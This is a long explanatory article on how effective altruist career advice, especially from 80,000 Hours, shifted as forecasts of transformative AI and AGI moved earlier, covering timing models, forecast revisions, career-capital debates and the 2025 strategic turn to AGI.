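# How effective altruist career advice has changed as AI timelines shortened

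## Before 2020: advice built for a forty-year career

Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, and then try to do it. They aim to count everyone's interests equally, regardless of where people live. They put much of their effort into choosing among cause areas, or broad problems such as global health, factory farming or the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some members donate part of their income. Others choose their jobs by the same reasoning, and 80,000 Hours is the best-known organisation advising them.

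Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. According to its "About" page, the two were about to graduate from Oxford and could find no career advice that even tried to compare how much good different jobs do. They gave a lecture on their early ideas that February. Several listeners changed their career plans, several asked for an organisation, and a full-time team followed in 2012. The name refers to the hours in a career of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. MacAskill's paper on replaceability (what would happen if someone else took the job) inspired the organisation, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on the history of 80,000 Hours* (2022).

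The advisers compare problems by importance (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how few people work on it and how little money it gets) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would make). Neglectedness matters because returns diminish, so the thousandth researcher on a disease usually adds less than the tenth. For jobs, the advisers consider how much good the person would do right away, how well the job suits them, and career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts, savings and reputation that let someone do more good later.

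### Earning to give, career capital and talent gaps

80,000 Hours first became known for earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The argument relied partly on replaceability. If a graduate turns down a charity job, the charity usually hires someone nearly as good, so the graduate would have added only the difference between them. A banker who donates half her pay, by contrast, gives money that the next applicant would probably have kept. In *Our mistakes*, a public log it maintained until early 2023, 80,000 Hours concedes that it presented replaceability too simply and may have led some people to refuse jobs they should have taken at high-impact organisations.

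According to the same log, many attendees at a San Francisco conference in August 2014 saw 80,000 Hours staff mainly as advocates of earning to give, though these attendees were supposedly the people who knew the organisation best. The next July, 80,000 Hours (2015) published a correction, for which it asked its own team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The median answer was 15%. Peter Hurford replied in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015) that the share should be closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, partly because effective altruist organisations could use a lot of donations for each person they employed. *Should you switch away from earning to give?*, a follow-up by the July post's author, added that only 10% of attendees at the movement's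 main conference planned to earn to give, and that organisations there, asked informally, felt only slightly shorter of people than of money.

In November, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that the shortage of people deserved more attention than the shortage of money. Readers took "talent gap" to mean that any talented person could find a job in the field, and some recent graduates who could not find one left disillusioned. Three years later, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) tried to clarify the term by explaining that problem areas lack people with particular skills, and that general ability is not enough.

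Career capital was similarly misunderstood. The 2016 career guide told readers to build it early, and engaged readers took this as advice to go into consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups. In its December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours distinguished flexible career capital, useful in many fields, from narrow career capital, useful in a few. It now preferred narrow career capital for people set on one of its top problems, and thought most of them should enter a priority field directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

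One reason it gave was that "discount rates" on committed, capable staff were high in some priority fields and seemed to be rising, meaning that employers valued such a person's work this year well above the same work in later years. High rates weaken the case for long preparation, so the advice was already moving towards acting sooner because of what employers reported needing. The evidence was weak, though. A year later the organisation wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its talent survey, especially the figures on discount rates and the value of recent hires.

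80,000 Hours kept a broad list of problems as its message changed. It has ranked the transition to powerful AI as the top problem since 2016, but it researched more than a dozen problem areas and didn't make AI the focus of its strategy until March 2025. Readers had assumed a narrower focus long before then. In early 2020 a staff member informally asked several engaged members of the community what 80,000 Hours believed. They thought it valued AI careers, relative to other ways of protecting the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did, and they expected it to want about twice as much of the movement's labour to go to AI. 80,000 Hours recorded this as its own mistake. By July 2022 it suspected that its recent content erred in the other direction.

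Even for AI safety (the technical, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI), the organisation recommended a slow route. Would-be technical researchers were to start with several years of graduate study. In early 2018, people in the field told staff that these researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning, a bar the organisation later relaxed to the top ten.

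### What a date for AGI changes

Whether several years of study make sense depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers define it differently, so a predicted date means little without a definition. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, best given as probabilities over a range of dates.

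A predicted date for AGI limits the years in which training can be useful. 80,000 Hours counts a working year as 2,000 hours, so a six-year doctorate takes 12,000 hours, or 15% of a forty-year career. If a person has only ten years in which they can most affect the outcome, the same doctorate takes up 60% of them. This comparison is crude, because work may continue after AGI appears. The 80,000 Hours "About" page now says that AI might shorten the average career, that the organisation would still want to help someone with 40,000 or 20,000 hours left, and that many careers will stay relevant well past the arrival of transformative AI.

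The date when people expect transformative AI also affects which problems look urgent. An earlier date changes their importance, neglectedness and tractability. More of the danger from AI then falls in years that today's workers can influence, and fewer people will have worked on it before that date. Thirty-year projects on other problems may produce results only after AI has transformed the world.

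In the 2010s, the usual estimates of when human-level AI would arrive left time for long training. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, surveyed 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the leading AI researchers in the sample, it was 2050. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites another survey, whose respondents put the 50% date at 2066. By any of these estimates, a student who began a doctorate in 2016 could expect to finish it well over a decade before the 50% date.

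### Which work should come first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) does the most good. Ord used the survey of 174 experts in this paper, which was the earliest careful treatment of the question among effective altruists.

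His case for waiting rests on what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind mattered, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. On this argument, an hour of work is worth more if it is done later, other things being equal.

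Ord described several kinds of work that gain from an early start. One is course setting, or correcting the direction of a movement, which is more valuable the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or a lasting gain in influence, brings benefits over all the years that remain. Growth means using labour now to produce more labour later, by investing money or by recruiting people who recruit others. He thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours later. He was least sure about serial depth, which means that some research has to go through stages in sequence, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

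Ord concluded that general-purpose resources and recruitment should come early, and specialised research on a particular risk should mostly come late. Assuming most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, he thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. He did not derive these figures. He allowed for some early technical research, mainly where it would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract. He expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, from movement building and course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

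Ord reasoned from a central date for AI's arrival, while Owen Cotton-Barratt, at the Future of Humanity Institute, considered the spread of possible dates. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) divided the future into a case where AI comes "soon", within twenty years, and a case where it comes "later", in the fifty years after that. He wrote that almost everyone thought "later" much more likely. Yet many people would still have the chance to prepare for late AI, and only those already at work could prepare for early AI. If returns diminish, an extra researcher focused on the early case adds more because the total effort on it is smaller. Later writers called this kind of advantage leverage.

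He put the argument into a formula. Suppose the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1 divided by the total that the problem will ever receive before the deadline. Writing S for the soon case and L for the later one, the relative value of work on the two is

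v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing each case, n is how relevant work done now will prove to be, and r is the total of relevant resources each case will receive.

This formula does not account for growth in the effort spent on a problem. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that this effort grows exponentially because past attention attracts more. Raising the accumulated work on a problem by 1% then leaves it 1% higher permanently, and under the logarithmic rule that gain is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The comparison therefore depends on how much effort it takes to add the 1%, which depends on h, the amount of work done so far. The formula becomes v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S). He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates.

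| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI soon against later | 8, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 5, from 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total resources before the deadline | 5, from 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015 | 5, from 1 to 10 | 3 |

Using the median estimates, the direct value of work on early AI is about 3.3 times that of work on late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). Counting only growth, the ratio is about 0.66 (0.22 × 3), which makes work on late AI worth about 1.5 times as much. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to lie between these figures and tentatively concluded that the field should give more attention to early AI. The estimates came from a few colleagues who disagreed widely, and he noted that using one person's estimates instead of another's could reverse the conclusion.

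Cotton-Barratt and Ord largely agree on the kinds of work needed. Preparation for late AI should aim to attract people and attention, while preparation for early AI means research on the problem itself, even if researchers must guess what the AI will look like. Cotton-Barratt adds that a movement should do some of both at once, in separate efforts, rather than recruit first and turn to research later.

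His formulas also show that a modest shortening of timelines was enough to tip the balance towards early AI, at least on these rough numbers. With the other medians fixed, the growth model starts to favour early AI once p(S)/p(L) passes one third, and beyond that point both models favour it. For someone who expects AI within the seventy years, that ratio means a 25% chance of its coming in the first twenty, compared with the roughly 18% implied by the 2015 median.

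Cotton-Barratt also thought it was hard to ask someone to give twenty years of a career to work aimed at early AI. If the right probability of early AI is 1%, the work will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases. He thought this deterred people more than the appeal of a vivid, nearby danger attracted them. He warned that if the work grew too large and gave the impression of confidence that AI was close, and AI then didn't arrive when expected, it could be harder to win attention for the later, more likely case.

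### Ngo's case for thinking in decades

By 2019 the main complaint among effective altruists was about jobs. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at DeepMind, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that most effective altruists should spend their first few working years, and possibly longer, building career capital, and that they overrated jobs at effective altruist organisations. He identified the assumptions his argument most depended on and admitted that he had not properly justified them.

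The most important assumption is that people do far less good in their first few years than they can later. Ngo's guess, which he called very uninformed, was that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. After some years of experience elsewhere, the same person might be worth more than ten times as much in the same role. He also assumed that the important skills transfer, so that someone who has led one team can usually lead another. The best mentors for most skills worked outside the movement, as did senior people with contacts the movement lacked. A member who rose high at the World Bank could influence whole governments, but nobody can plan for that at graduation, so people have to enter a range of fields and see where they do well.

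Ngo put only part of the blame on 80,000 Hours. The people who gave out advice and money mostly worked at effective altruist organisations, so jobs there carried status whatever the written guidance said. Each organisation also had reason to encourage as many applicants as it could. He asked readers to distinguish the movement's current shortages from those it would face in 10 to 20 years. If the movement would need experienced people with strong networks by then, its young members had to start gaining that experience now. In a footnote he called it silly to stop at 20 years, given how much of effective altruism concerns the long-term future.

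A member of 80,000 Hours' staff, whom Ngo addressed as Michelle, agreed that people should plan over decades and that the great majority of the most impactful jobs lay outside the movement's own organisations, but she disagreed about how broadly to prepare. Ngo had cited Jason Matheny, the founder of an AI policy think tank in Washington, as someone whose networks and credentials mattered as much as his skills. Michelle replied that they were valuable because he had built them in national security and emerging technology, and that a career in management consulting would not have let him found the think tank. She suggested asking which of two jobs would leave a person further ahead in a priority field in five to ten years, and said that in the organisation's experience it was more often the narrower one.

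Ngo accepted that a think tank was an excellent first job, but said there were few such openings and that most graduates faced a harsher choice. He worried more broadly that the movement kept fitting people to whatever jobs it currently thought important. Politics had become a recommended path only recently, and people who had followed the earlier advice were not in politics when the movement wanted them there. Another commenter recalled that only a few years before, social pressure had discouraged people from working at effective altruist organisations, and that the talk of talent gaps was meant to correct this. Neither Ngo nor Michelle had data on how people who followed each strategy fared. In its review that December, 80,000 Hours did list its failure to make clear that high-impact jobs existed outside the movement as a mistake, and it added many more of them to its job board.

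The two were arguing about what Ord called self-improvement, and both assumed there would be time for it to pay off. One commenter questioned this, writing that some people in the movement had become emotionally convinced of a substantial chance of AGI within ten years. The commenter said that thinking about a long-term career "can feel absurd" to these people, who felt they had to contribute at once. The commenter called this a strain of apocalyptic thinking and cited a recent remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Someone replied that the phenomenon was real, though perhaps not widespread, and the discussion turned to whether Yudkowsky had been joking.

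## 2020 to 2024: forecasts shorten and advisers disagree on what follows

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she set the threshold for transformative AI at economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would double the economy every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

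Cotra used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to set the size of a transformative AI model, then worked out how much data and computing power developers would need to train one. She used forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets to estimate when somebody could afford to do it. Her median date was about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, cautioned on his blog, Cold Takes, that the method does not pinpoint the most likely year. A breakthrough in algorithms could bring the date forward, and some tasks might prove too hard for AI to learn by trial and error.

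Two years later Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader suggested adding "median" and the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that people wouldn't conclude that the world was safe until 2040.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra's date in 2020 | Cotra's date in 2022 |
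|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

What she had seen and worked out since 2020 raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds.

New evidence accounted for only part of this. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she now thought a system could be transformative if it automated most of the research and engineering that produces better AI. In 2020 she had assumed that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By her 2022 reasoning, if people alone needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped the field up tenfold would cut that to one. Such systems would also not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which had been one of the more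 demanding requirements in her report. Further down the list, she noted that AI had kept improving with scale, that it had exceeded forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, and that her 2020 figure for computing power per dollar had been nearly ten times too low.

One commenter doubted that automated researchers would lead to explosive progress. He argued that computing power already limits AI research, so automating the researchers' work would not make the computers run any faster. He added that the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came mostly from simple techniques and a great deal of computing. A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra's report had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, estimating 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%. She had warned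 in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part.

Other forecasts also moved, though each had its own target. Toby Ord recounts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that drop, so the expected date became about 40 years earlier. Ord describes the target simply as AGI, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Cotra's.

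Researchers who had presented at the leading AI conferences estimated when AI would reach a more demanding milestone, with unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their timelines shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though individual answers still varied widely. In 2023 Cotra and two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the ranges of years they thought possible overlapped a good deal.

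The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines also changed. Forethought's essay cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years. People with "long" timelines expected no sign of AGI for the next 30 years, and perhaps no AGI this century. By the middle of the 2020s, many of them expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

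### Karnofsky: get good at something, then look for the opening

Cotra wasn't sure that moving around within this range should change many decisions. She had already steered her career in a direction that looked about as good, or better, on the new dates. She expected the main change to be that she would speak more urgently when recruiting people to AI safety. She also worried about her own judgement, because most of her friends believed in short timelines. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, which is what most of the world would have said.

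Karnofsky's career advice from these years barely depended on AI timelines. Karnofsky (2021) wrote *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* for people whose main concern is the long-run future. He thought 80,000 Hours tended to describe paths into particular roles on particular problems. He preferred to start from aptitudes, such as running organisations, communicating with a certain audience, software engineering, information security or getting on in government. A person can build any of these at ordinary employers, then apply it to whichever problem needs it. He argued that finding an open job on a chosen path depends partly on luck, whereas people can usually find out within a few years whether they are good at something.

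Karnofsky therefore told people early in their careers to care more about performing well than about their employer's mission. He expected differences between people within an aptitude to matter more than the choice of aptitude. Someone who excelled in an unrelated job, and was truly prepared to leave it when a good opportunity came, would often do more good in expectation than someone performing less well in a top-priority job. This resembles Ngo's case for career capital, but Karnofsky added that a late career change could mean losing pay, status and comfort, and he treated being ready for it as an achievement in itself.

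Karnofsky had also published odds, which Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* restated in February 2023. He thought AI that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology would more likely than not be developed this century, and he put the chance of it within about 15 years at more than 10%. Odds like these give a reason to start soon, but most of the probability falls in years when today's students would be experienced workers.

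The 2023 post listed jobs he wished more people would pursue, in fields including AI safety research and engineering, information security, government, politics and forecasting. He warned that government work would probably take a long time to have an effect. He told readers not to assume that technical work required a particular degree or years of experience, because he had seen people from physics and other backgrounds succeed extremely quickly. He thought information security was perhaps as important as alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and easier to enter, because many security specialists outside AI could train newcomers.

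Yet he thought it was bad to rush into a job that was only a moderate fit, and better to build skills outside AI while waiting for a great one. He advised people to "jog, don't sprint", having met some who believed that the stakes obliged them to work without rest, which he considered harmful to their health and judgement.

By January 2024 Karnofsky was more encouraging. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, he recalled that two years earlier he had found it hard to name concrete openings. Now he could name the UK's AI Safety Institute, fellowships leading into policy jobs in Washington, the safety teams of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Many of these employers wanted software engineers with no background in AI. He wrote that the right moment might have come for anyone who had been waiting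 for it, because there were now jobs at organisations with clear goals. He cited no new forecast. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Lawsen on the year that matters most

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded after the release of GPT-4, Alex Lawsen, who managed the group's career advisers, said he often saw people make the mistake of feeling obliged to work on AI immediately. He considered it reasonable to think AGI was a few decades away, in which case people still had about a career's length and should build career capital as usual. Dropping everything made sense, he argued, only if AGI would come within a few years and any work done after it would be useless. He granted that someone who knew both to be true should do so.

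In his view, nobody sensible knew that. When people told him they had ten-year timelines, they usually meant that ten years was their median estimate. Such a person might put a 15% chance on AGI arriving in the next three years, 35% on the seven years after that and 25% on the following seven, with the remaining 25% spread thinly over a century. He thought they should ask in which year their own work would do the most good, which might not be the year AGI is most likely to arrive.

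A newcomer who needs five years of training to become useful can do almost nothing if AGI comes in three, so the chance of that happening is a poor reason to skip the training. Lawsen compared this with a research project that takes seven years and without which AI cannot be made safe. Even with a 90% chance of AGI within seven years, people should still start the project, because the only hope is that AGI takes longer. He didn't think such a project existed, but he thought most careers were a little like it.

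Lawsen also believed that most useful alignment work would happen shortly before AGI, when researchers could see what kind of system they were dealing with, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. If so, someone with ten years left might sensibly spend seven or eight of them preparing. His main example was a doctorate for a person who wanted to be a research scientist at a major AI company, where the qualification would matter. It could be worth seven years even if none of the research bore on safety, though he expected the best programmes to allow relevant work. This was narrower than the 2018 advice to aim for a top doctoral programme, and he added that many people should turn down doctorates for reasons unrelated to timelines.

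He still thought that anyone offered a good engineering post on an alignment team should probably take it right away, since people often learn a job best by doing it. He worried about people who couldn't get such a post and settled for something worse. Some new graduates tried independent research with little feedback or supervision. More often, he saw people doing organisational work they disliked because it might help slightly sooner, when they should have been testing themselves as researchers.

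### When training beats acting

A simple calculation shows how much this advice depends on the numbers. Suppose a person can start work now and produce one unit of useful output a year. Alternatively, the person can train for k years, producing nothing, and then produce m units a year. If T years remain in which the work can matter, training wins when

m(T − k) > T, which is the same as T > mk/(m − 1).

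If five years of training triples a person's output, the break-even point is 15/2, or 7.5 years. The table gives the break-even point in years for other cases. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Training multiplies output by | 2 years of training | 5 years of training | 7 years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 |

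Cotra's median forecast was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away in 2022. If training triples output, a seven-year doctorate leads to more total work than starting immediately at both dates, so the twelve-year drop doesn't change the choice. With five years left, as in the later Metaculus forecast, neither five-year nor seven-year training does so at any multiplier in the table, but a two-year course that doubles output still does. A forecast can therefore shorten by many years before it changes a student's decision.

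Lawsen's suggestion of spending seven of ten remaining years on preparation produces more work than starting immediately only if the preparation multiplies yearly output by more than 3.3. With eight years of preparation, the multiplier has to exceed 5. Ngo's guess of more than ten would be enough in both cases, but neither he nor Lawsen had measured the multiplier, and it surely varies a great deal between people.

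The rule assumes T is known, but uncertainty about T tends to favour training. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to come in 2 years or in 12 expects it in 7 years on average, just below the break-even of 7.5, so the rule favours acting now. But acting now yields 7 units on average, while five years of training yields nothing in the early case and 21 units in the late one, an average of 10.5. Training does better because a trainee who runs out of time loses only the small amount that an untrained person would have produced, which is Lawsen's point about newcomers.

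The rule also assumes that trainees do nothing useful during their five years. If they work at half the ordinary rate, perhaps because their doctoral research bears on safety, the break-even falls from 7.5 years to 6.25. Another assumption, that a person who starts now never improves, favors training. Someone who would become just as good after five years on the job has no reason to train first, which is why Lawsen told people with good offers to accept them.

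Finally, the rule counts every year equally, which leaves out the leverage that Cotton-Barratt saw in work aimed at early AI. In the example with AGI in 2 or 12 years, acting now is better if a year of work in the early case is worth more than 4.5 times as much as a year in the late case. In his colleagues' median estimates, with the probabilities left out, that ratio was 3 on one model and 15 on the other. Those estimates covered much longer periods, so they apply only roughly here, but they are large enough to make the choice uncertain.

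In a written response to Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, Lawsen argued that this kind of leverage mattered less for an individual than for a funder or an organisation like Todd's. As more people join a field, an experienced researcher or manager has more newcomers to guide, so early training can become more valuable. If the most useful work does come just before AGI, people lose little by spending years in training, provided they finish in time.

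His argument is strongest for people who can contribute little now, could contribute several times more after training, and think there is a good chance that AGI is more than ten years away. He went further when he said that timelines would have to be "really, really, really short" to justify switching to quicker impact. But for a seven-year training plan, a ten-year timeline is already close to break-even, and someone with a decent job offer could reasonably take the job.

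### A warning about being early

In 2023 well-known scientists and company heads began to warn publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and politicians took notice. That year a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this campaign might have succeeded too soon. Its author couldn't rule out dangerous AI within ten years, but thought it would probably take longer, perhaps more than 20 or 30 years, and said this was an intuition without a rigorous model behind it.

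The author imagined the public looking back from 2028. In this scenario, AI has brought benefits and the more ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted, and talk of extinction seems silly. Politicians who staked their reputations on warning about it are embarrassed. The real danger is only now approaching, and leaders are harder to persuade a second time. Cotton-Barratt had raised much the same worry in 2015, before such warnings had a large audience.

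The post advised people to say plainly that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, and that work on AI risk should begin now because it takes time and AI could arrive early. It also advised them to avoid triumphalism, cooperate with AI ethics researchers on shared aims such as outside testing and licensing, and plan for a political backlash. The post was about public messages, but the worry extends to careers, since a student who trains for ten years to advise governments on AI risk needs those governments to still be willing to listen.

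The first commenter doubted that anyone would feel misled, arguing that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would see that more was coming. The author called this a strong counter-argument and judged it plausible to likely. Another commenter thought it overwhelmingly likely, because even if research stopped, new applications would continue to affect people's lives for years.

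Another commenter disagreed with both of them, arguing that if impressive systems caused no disaster, the public would be less willing to believe in the danger, and critics would accuse those who had worried of slowing down something wonderful. If there were harms, the commenter expected people to complain about jobs and misinformation, which might do little to make AI safer. Someone replied that AI would keep causing visible harm as it spread, and pointed to a recent case in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to a suicide. The commenter answered that finding the technology strange would not change people's minds if they benefited from it.

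## March 2025: 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its new efforts would mainly go towards helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. AI was already at the top of its list of problems, and many of its staff considered AI risk their most important priority. But now the organisation would do almost no research into good careers in other cause areas.

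80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing on AGI. First, it thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Second, laws and norms for AGI had not yet settled, so people could still influence them. Third, it believed it could help more people do so while they still could. Someone with longer timelines could accept the second reason, since governments may settle rules for AI well before AGI arrives. Many critics disputed the third, because it depends on comparing what 80,000 Hours could add on AI with what it would stop doing elsewhere.

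It also set four goals for 2025. Staff would study the biggest risks from advanced AI and how to reduce them. They would explain those risks, and what people could do about them, in articles, podcasts and videos. They would connect more people with jobs by expanding their headhunting and approaching promising candidates directly. They would also try to work faster, automate more and hire more people, especially to produce content. The announcement included no numerical targets for these goals.

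### What changed for readers and listeners

The biggest change was to the articles. Existing pages on other problems would stay online, perhaps less prominently, but readers could assume that 80,000 Hours would publish nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Staff would choose topics by how much the work would help AI go better, so they could still cover subjects such as pandemics, where AI increases the danger. They also went ahead with a book version of the general career guide, which was nearly ready and had a publisher.

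Luisa, a member of the podcast team, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that about 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had been about AI. 80,000 Hours tentatively expected that share to rise from about a third to about 80% over the next two years. Luisa had loved making episodes on global health and the welfare of insects and wild animals, and was sad there would be fewer of them.

The advisers had less to change because they already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. The job board would keep listing jobs outside AI but hold them to a higher standard. It would keep them because adding a listing takes little time away from finding AI jobs. Conor, who worked on the board, said the team would spend less time looking for new openings in global health, animal welfare and climate. It would still list jobs that were easy to find through trusted evaluators.

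80,000 Hours called the move a bet that might not work out, but thought it was the right one given what it knew. It believed that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI, but that personal fit still mattered and not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. It suggested that people check whether their plans matched their own best-guess timelines, and whether their work, whatever the cause, should aim for results sooner. Its primer for a new AGI career guide, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, told people who couldn't change jobs that they could donate, spread clear thinking about AGI or prepare to switch later.

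### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

On the forum, 80,000 Hours supported the 2030 date mostly with links, including one to the Metaculus forecast. A commenter objected strongly to that forecast, pointing out that an AI could meet much of Metaculus's definition of AGI by passing tests of coding and general knowledge and assembling a complicated model car. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, and AI systems were still bad at staying coherent for that long. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. His team mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind, though he thought AI could become strategically important before meeting it, for example by automating AI research.

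On its own site, 80,000 Hours linked instead to *The Case for AGI by 2030*, a new article by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Todd defined AGI roughly as AI that matches people at almost all knowledge work. He first wrote that each year, developers had been using over four times as much computation to train the largest models, and better algorithms had made each unit of computation go about three times as far. Together, these gains multiplied "effective compute" by about 12 a year.

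Todd estimated that effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs, and GPT-4. At twelvefold growth a year, another increase of that size would take about five years (12⁵ is roughly 250,000), until around 2028. Todd expected a model of that scale to cost about $10 billion to train, which the largest technology companies could afford.

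Besides larger models, Todd's four drivers of progress included reinforcement learning, which developers had begun using to teach models to reason. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, and the developers adjust it to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023 GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, scored 70% in autumn 2024, about as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. The Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of training, so Todd thought richer companies could scale it up about a thousandfold. Each model's correct solutions could also help train the next, which eased the worry that developers would run out of data.

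The third driver was letting models think longer about each question. The fourth was turning them into agents by giving them memory and tools so they could carry out a long series of steps. To illustrate why agents might improve suddenly, Todd noted that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 10% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 80%.

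Todd's main evidence that agents were improving was METR's measure of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds, GPT-4 a few minutes, and the newest models just under an hour. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four since 2024. Even at the slower rate, he expected AI to handle software and AI research tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028.

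Todd did not expect the inputs to keep growing this fast much beyond 2030. A further tenfold increase in training would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%. Factories would struggle to make enough chips, and the supply of new researchers would eventually run short. He concluded that either AI would become useful enough to pay for its own growth and help with AI research, or progress would slow. In his rough sketch, the yearly chance of AGI rose until about 2027, then declined to perhaps a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s.

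This pattern gives less reason for long training than the broad spread of dates Lawsen had described. A student who began a seven-year doctorate in 2025 would finish in 2032, after the years Todd considered most likely. The doctorate could still be useful if progress slowed, which Todd thought was about as likely as not.

Todd gave roughly even odds to AI with transformative effects by 2030, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He was mainly forecasting AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. He thought AI that did almost all remote work better and more cheaply than people might take longer, because businesses would need time to adopt it. The article did not claim that most office jobs would be gone by 2030.

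Todd also gave what he considered the best argument against his view. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy work that requires a lot of context. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because it has no quick, checkable answers, and most professional jobs involve a lot of it. If coding is half of a software engineer's job, making the coding ten times faster does not quite double the engineer's output. AI revenue might then be too low to justify training runs above $10 billion, and progress would slow sharply after 2028. Todd answered that AI was becoming able to complete longer tasks, and that an AI good enough at short tasks could probably break long ones into parts. He said that whether this trend would continue was perhaps the central question in AI forecasting.

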